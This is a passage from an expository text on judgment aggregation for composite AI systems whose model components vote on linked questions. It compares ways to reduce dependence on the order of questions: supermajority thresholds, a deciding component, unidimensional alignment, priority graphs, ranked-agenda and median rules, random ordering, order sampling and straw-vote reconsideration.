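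## Ways to reduce dependence on the order, and their costs

Under any voting rule that meets the four conditions of List's Theorem 5, the order can affect the outcome in some cases. A designer who wants less path dependence must therefore give up one of these conditions, or accept the dependence and limit how anyone can exploit it. List examines three options, which give up complete answers, equal weight, or the freedom to hold any coherent set of judgments.

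### Requiring more than a majority

Under the unanimity rule, the composite accepts a proposition only if every component does. Its answers are consistent because each component is coherent and holds all of them. For the same reason, the composite accepts everything on the list that those answers imply. The order therefore makes no difference. In the service example, the components agree only in saying no to exceeding the cap. Each of the three extensions has two supporters and one opponent, so the composite leaves all three undecided.

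Leaving a question undecided still has practical effects. If the composite serves only the groups it has decided to serve, it expands nowhere, although every component voted for two extensions. That outcome goes against six of the twelve votes, as many as overspending does. The outcome also comes to depend on how the questions are worded. If the planner had asked whether to leave out hospitals, schools and households, and the composite left out a group only after a unanimous yes, it would serve all three and break the cap that every component voted to keep.

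Because requiring unanimity tends to cause stalemate, List calculates how far a designer can lower the threshold. For a list of m questions, the composite's answers are always consistent if each needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the components. Fewer than 1/m of the components then reject each accepted answer. Since there are at most m accepted answers, at least one component accepts them all, and because that component is consistent, the composite's answers are too. With the four service questions, the threshold is more than three quarters, which for three components still means unanimity. In general, a composite can tolerate a single dissenter only if it has more components than questions.

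The same argument works if m is replaced by the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. If a list has 20 questions but no minimal inconsistent set contains more than three answers, a threshold just over two thirds is enough, instead of one over 95 per cent.

A threshold below unanimity prevents one order from giving "yes" and another "no", but one order can still give "yes" while another gives no answer, as happened with the four components judging the patch. High thresholds are therefore better suited to drastic actions, where doing nothing is a tolerable result, than to routine planning.

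### Letting one component decide

Adopting one component's judgments on every question also makes the order irrelevant. In the service example, the composite serves the two groups that the deciding component favours and never overspends.

If one component decides, the composite loses what the other components know, and whoever appoints the deciding component gains the power to choose the result. Someone who appoints it after seeing the votes can still get three of the four results that the order could produce. Appointing it beforehand, based on its record of accuracy, leaves less room for steering. Either way, the deciding component's answers must be consistent with each other, and they may not be if it answers each question in a separate session.

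### When the components line up

List's third way out depends on what he calls unidimensional alignment. The votes are aligned in this way if the components can be arranged in a single row so that, for every question, all those that say yes are on one side of all those that say no. The table adapts his five-member example to the service questions, with the components most willing to spend placed on the left.

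| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Schools | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Households | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Exceed the cap | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Component C, in the middle, agrees with the majority on every question, because a majority that starts from one end of the row always includes the middle component. The majority's answers are therefore as consistent as C's, and every order leads to them. With an even number of components, two share the middle, and the composite leaves open the questions on which they differ. List proves that on profiles of this kind, majority voting is the only rule that weighs components equally, settles every question that isn't tied and never depends on the order.

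The original service profile cannot be arranged this way. Each extension is opposed by a single component, which would have to be placed at an end of the row. There are three such components, but a row has only two ends. If component 3 had opposed serving households, the arrangement 2, 1, 3 would work and component 1's judgments would prevail.

A designer can enforce alignment instead of hoping for it, but only by refusing some votes, and whoever refuses them gains much of the control over the decision. If the designer of the service composite discarded component 3, the other two would agree on hospitals and on keeping to the cap, and would tie on the rest. Discarding component 2 would secure schools instead, and discarding component 1 would secure households.

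Components may also become aligned without being forced to. List suggests that people can agree on what divides them, such as a scale from liberal to conservative, while taking different positions on it. Components that talk before voting might reach such agreement, but discussion would bring back the influence of speaking order that Xu and colleagues measured, and the alignment might not carry over to the next task.

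Alignment guarantees that the order won't matter, but it isn't necessary. If three components each favoured a different one of three extensions, they could not be aligned, yet the majority would reject all three, which is a consistent set of answers. A program should therefore test directly whether the majority answers are consistent. If they are, the composite can adopt them and needs no further remedy for that profile.

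### Putting premises first

Another approach keeps an order but bases it on the content of the questions. For Dietrich, one proposition is relevant to another if the members' judgments on the first should count in forming the group's judgment on the second. When relevance means being a premise, and no chain of premises leads back to its starting point, the relevance relation forms what he calls a priority graph.

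The composite first votes on the propositions that have no premises. It votes on a later proposition only if its decisions on the premises don't imply an answer. Propositions that are not premises for one another need no order. Each proposition can also have its own voting method, so that, for example, physicists decide about physics.

In the patch example, this means deciding by the premises, so the composite deploys the patch. In the service example, a designer could treat the three extensions as premises and the cap as the conclusion. The composite then accepts all three extensions and must exceed the cap. This removes the agenda setter's choice, but it produces the only reachable result that no component holds.

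A defender of this result could call the components' agreement to reject overspending "spurious", because they don't agree on how to avoid it. Dietrich uses that term when members share a judgment but not the reasons for it, and notes that many people think such agreements lack force. But each component may have started from the cap and dropped an extension to respect it, in which case the cap is a reason they share. Calling their agreement spurious presupposes that the extensions are the premises, which is the point in dispute.

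Suppose the designer makes the cap a premise for each extension, with no priority among the extensions. The composite votes to keep to the cap. That decision alone does not determine whether to accept the extension for hospitals, schools or households, so the composite votes on each and accepts all three, contradicting its decision on the cap. Dietrich's theorem on priority graphs gives conditions that rule out such contradictions. The premises of a proposition's premises must also be relevant to that proposition, and answers that are consistent within each branch of the graph must also be consistent across branches. The three extensions violate the second condition because the budget links them.

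To repair the graph, the designer has to rank the extensions, for example by treating the decisions on hospitals and schools as premises for the decision on households. The content of the questions gives no reason to prefer that ranking to any other, and the ranking determines who goes without the service.

#### Who decides what counts as a premise

Dietrich takes the relevance relation as given. Peleg and Zamir find this arbitrary and try to derive relevance from the logic of the questions. They define an earlier question as relevant to a later one if some answer to it, combined with other earlier answers, implies an answer to the later question that the other answers alone do not imply.

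By this definition, each extension in the service example is relevant to the cap when the cap comes last. When the cap comes first, it is relevant to whichever extension comes last. The definition counts only earlier questions, so it describes the logical links within an order someone has already chosen and cannot show that the order was right.

Peleg and Zamir also hold that every problem of this kind has a natural order. In the contract case, they say, the judges would naturally ask whether the contract is valid and then whether the defendant broke it. The claim is plausible in a court, where the law states the conditions for liability, but much less so for the service, where a planner could defend putting the cap first or last.

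Whoever labels some propositions as premises therefore has a form of the agenda-setter's power. A designer can limit this power by having people agree on the graph before any component votes, and by using the same graph for every task of the same type. This makes it harder to choose an order to get a desired result. The graph's built-in bias remains, however, and if that bias changes outcomes, List considers it crucial to justify the chosen order.

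The sequential rule depends on the order of the questions, but adding questions to the end of the list never changes the earlier answers, so a composite can act on each answer as soon as it has it. Peleg and Zamir make this advantage precise, and another of their conditions shows a weakness. The next answer depends on the earlier decisions but not on the votes behind them, so a decision made by two votes to one constrains later answers as much as a unanimous one.

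### Settling the largest majorities first

The ranked-agenda rule uses the information that the sequential rule ignores. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) defines it along with several other rules that appear in earlier work under various names. When the questions compare pairs of options, the ranked-agenda rule amounts to ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987.

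The composite lists every possible answer from most supporters to fewest. It then goes down the list and accepts each answer that is consistent with those it has already accepted. If several answers have equal support, it tries them in every order and returns all the results.

In the service example, the composite first accepts the answer "no" on exceeding the cap, which has three votes, so it can no longer overspend. The "yes" answers on hospitals, schools and households come next, with two votes each. Any two of them fit under the cap, but all three don't. The rule therefore returns three results, each leaving out a different group, and the votes give no reason to prefer one of them.

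With an odd number of components, the ranked-agenda rule is the sequential priority procedure with an order computed from the votes. It never overrules a unanimous judgment, which no fixed order can guarantee on the service questions. Unanimous judgments come at the top of the list, and they are consistent with one another because every component holds all of them. In the profile where every component judged that households should be served but putting the cap first excluded them, the ranked-agenda rule always serves households. The only tie is over which of the other three majority answers to overrule.

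### Minimising total disagreement

A composite can compare complete results and choose the one closest to the votes, instead of building a result question by question. Dietrich cites Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, and Gabriella Pigozzi, among those who developed this distance-based approach in the 2000s. The distance between two sets of answers is the number of questions on which they differ. The median rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from the components' answers.

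| Result | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and schools | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hospitals and households | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Schools and households | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospitals only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| All three, over the cap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The median rule also rejects overspending and leaves the same three-way tie. Serving only hospitals, which no order can produce, is closer to the votes than the overspending that some orders produce.

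The two rules can give different results. In the repairs example, the ranking b, c, d, a has 6 disagreements with the components, three other reachable rankings have 7, and the one that puts d first has 10. The median rule therefore chooses only b, c, d, a. The ranked-agenda rule starts with the unanimous judgment that c is more urgent than d, which excludes only the ranking with d first and leaves the other four tied.

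#### Why add the distances as they are

Nehring and colleagues place the median rule in a family of rules that raise each distance to some power before adding. In their example, 20 per cent of people want no inheritance tax, 35 per cent want a rate of 10 per cent and 45 per cent want a rate of 50 per cent. As the power approaches zero, the rule becomes plurality voting, which picks the most common complete view, here 50 per cent. A power of one gives the median, 10 per cent. A power of two gives roughly the average, 26 per cent, and very high powers give the midpoint of the extremes, 25 per cent.

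Nehring and colleagues prove that the median rule is the only one in this family that always follows the majority answers when they are consistent, provided the list allows at least one view to lie strictly between two others. In the tax example, 55 per cent of people want a rate below 50 per cent, but plurality voting overrules them.

Using a very high power amounts to minimising the largest disagreement with any single component. In the service example, this rule does not exclude overspending, because no component differs from the overspending result on more than two questions. The same is true of the three tied results and of serving nobody, so the rule leaves a five-way tie.

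#### What the two rules give up

The median rule counts disagreements question by question, so its result depends on how finely the planner divides the questions. Suppose the planner replaces each extension question with four that must all get the same answer: whether to fund, staff, schedule and announce the extension. Leaving out one group now produces 16 disagreements, while serving everyone and exceeding the cap produces 15. The median rule therefore exceeds the cap, even though the vote to keep it was unanimous. The ranked-agenda rule still settles the cap first, so it stays within it.

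Lang and colleagues call a rule agenda separable if it gives the same answers whether the composite handles two unconnected sets of questions together or separately. In their example, people label one photograph as showing Paris or not and another as showing Rome or not, with landmarks as the reasons. Judgments about the Colosseum should not affect whether the first photograph shows Paris. The ranked-agenda and median rules are agenda separable, so under them a component cannot change the answer about Paris by misreporting its judgments about Rome. The rule that minimises the largest disagreement lacks this property.

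A component can still gain from misreporting on linked questions. Lang and colleagues note that protection from dishonest votes requires each collective answer to depend only on the votes about that question. Neither rule meets this condition. The false vote that helped component 3 earlier also helps it under both rules. If component 3 claims to oppose serving schools, the majority favours serving hospitals and households, which is consistent with the cap. Both rules then produce that result, and component 3 avoids a tie in which households might have lost.

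Both rules also need every vote before they can settle any question. A composite that must tell the hospitals its decision today, before it knows next month's questions, cannot use either rule to make it. The number of complete results that the median rule may have to compare can also double with each added question.

### Whoever breaks the tie keeps some of the power

Lang and colleagues describe a simple way to get a single result, which is to rank all the possible results in advance and take the highest one among those tied. In the service example, whoever writes the ranking can no longer make the composite overspend, but can still choose which group to leave out.

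Measured against a random choice among the tied results, the power to exclude households is 67 percentage points, down from 75 for a setter who controls the whole order. The power to include them is 33 points, up from 25. The ranked-agenda and median rules therefore remove the most objectionable outcome in this example but leave the dispute over households largely unchanged.

Ties become less likely as the number of components grows. With three components, a majority can only be two to one or three to nothing. Suppose instead that nine components each favour two extensions within the cap, and that hospitals get seven votes, schools six and households five. Every group still has a majority, so an agenda-setter could obtain any of the four results. Both rules choose hospitals and schools without a tie. But if the nine components are copies of one model, the one-vote margin between schools and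 households may reflect a shared quirk or chance in a single run, and a designer should hesitate to rely on it.

The components could also break the tie themselves by ranking the three results, though their rankings may form a cycle.

### Drawing the order by lot

Choosing the order at random prevents the planner, or anyone else, from picking an order to get a particular result, and it changes nothing else in the pipeline. However, the composite in the service example would still overspend a quarter of the time. If it decides on the cap first and randomizes only the order of the extensions, it never overspends on this profile and leaves out each group a third of the time.

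Choosing the order by lot works only if nobody can repeat the draw. If a planner can secretly redraw until it gets an order that lets it overspend, it will succeed within ten draws about 94 per cent of the time. The designer therefore has to fix the source of randomness beforehand and log every draw.

Random orders also make a composite less predictable, since two identical requests can get opposite answers. Randomizing may spread the losses fairly over hundreds of small tasks, but it helps little when a decision is made only once and cannot be undone.

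### Comparing several orders

A composite can also run the questions in several orders and flag every answer that changes, but the number of orders grows very fast.

| Questions | Possible orders | Groups of majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 256 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 4,096 |

Trying every order of 12 questions would take five and a half days at a thousand reruns a second. If the votes are recorded, searching the groups in the last column finds every reachable result without any reruns.

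Sampling is more useful for a live pipeline, where the components may change their judgments as the order changes. With eight questions, trying every order once would take 28 days at a minute per run. If a share p of the orders produces a result, the probability that n random orders all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table below assumes that the order alone determines the result.

| Share of orders that lead to the result | 10 orders all miss it | 100 orders all miss it | 1,000 orders all miss it |
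|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (exceed the cap) | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6% (put repair d first) | 53% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Five random orders are usually enough to show that the result in the service example depends on the order, since all five agree in only one in 256 samples. Finding every possible result takes a larger sample. If 300 random orders agree, any particular alternative result very probably comes from fewer than 1 per cent of the orders. This is reassuring when the order is chosen at random, but much less so when an informed setter chooses it, because the setter needs only one order that gives the result they want.

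Sampling also cannot reveal that the planner left out or bundled questions, and in live runs the designer has to allow for chance variation.

A flag identifies an answer that depends on the order but does not correct it. In the service example, a full check flags all four questions, including the cap, on which the components were unanimous. A composite that accepted only unflagged answers would decide nothing, less than it decides under the unanimity rule. But in the 100-hour computing budget, only six of the 300 questions would get a flag. The composite could settle the rest and send a person a narrow question about two hours. These checks are therefore most useful when the conflict is confined to a few answers.

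### Going back to earlier answers

The remaining remedy is to stop treating earlier answers as binding. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure, in which a group votes provisionally on each question and checks the answer against its earlier ones. When answers conflict, the members consider all the answers involved and decide whether to give up the new one or an old one. This differs from automatically reversing the oldest answer, because age alone does not count against an answer.

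In the service example, the conflict appears at the fourth question in every order and always involves the same four answers, so the order no longer determines what the group has to choose between. If each component voted to give up the answer it originally rejected, component 1 would give up households, component 2 schools and component 3 hospitals. No component would give up the cap. The procedure blocks overspending and produces the same three-way tie as the ranked-agenda and median rules.

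The system can resolve conflicts between judgments better if its components reconsider them. A component that learns that the money will cover only two of three popular extensions to a service has a reason to ask which group needs the service most, a question that was not on the original list. Its new judgment may therefore be better informed than its first. But if the components discuss the conflict in a shared conversation, the first to speak may sway the others, so the designer should show the conflict to each component separately and collect the new votes at the same time.

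When a profile contains several conflicts, the order can still determine which one the group meets first. In the repairs example, majorities put a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of a. They also put b ahead of d and d ahead of a. Giving up "a ahead of b" would resolve both cycles. A group that compares a, b and c first might instead give up "b ahead of c", which leaves the cycle through d and forces the group to overrule a second majority later. The group can remove this dependence on the order by collecting all the provisional votes first and then looking at every conflict at once.

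Reconsideration requires extra model calls and a limit on the number of rounds, since the components may never agree. It also works only on decisions the composite can reverse, so a composite that relies on straw votes has to postpone each irreversible step until it has settled every question linked to that step.
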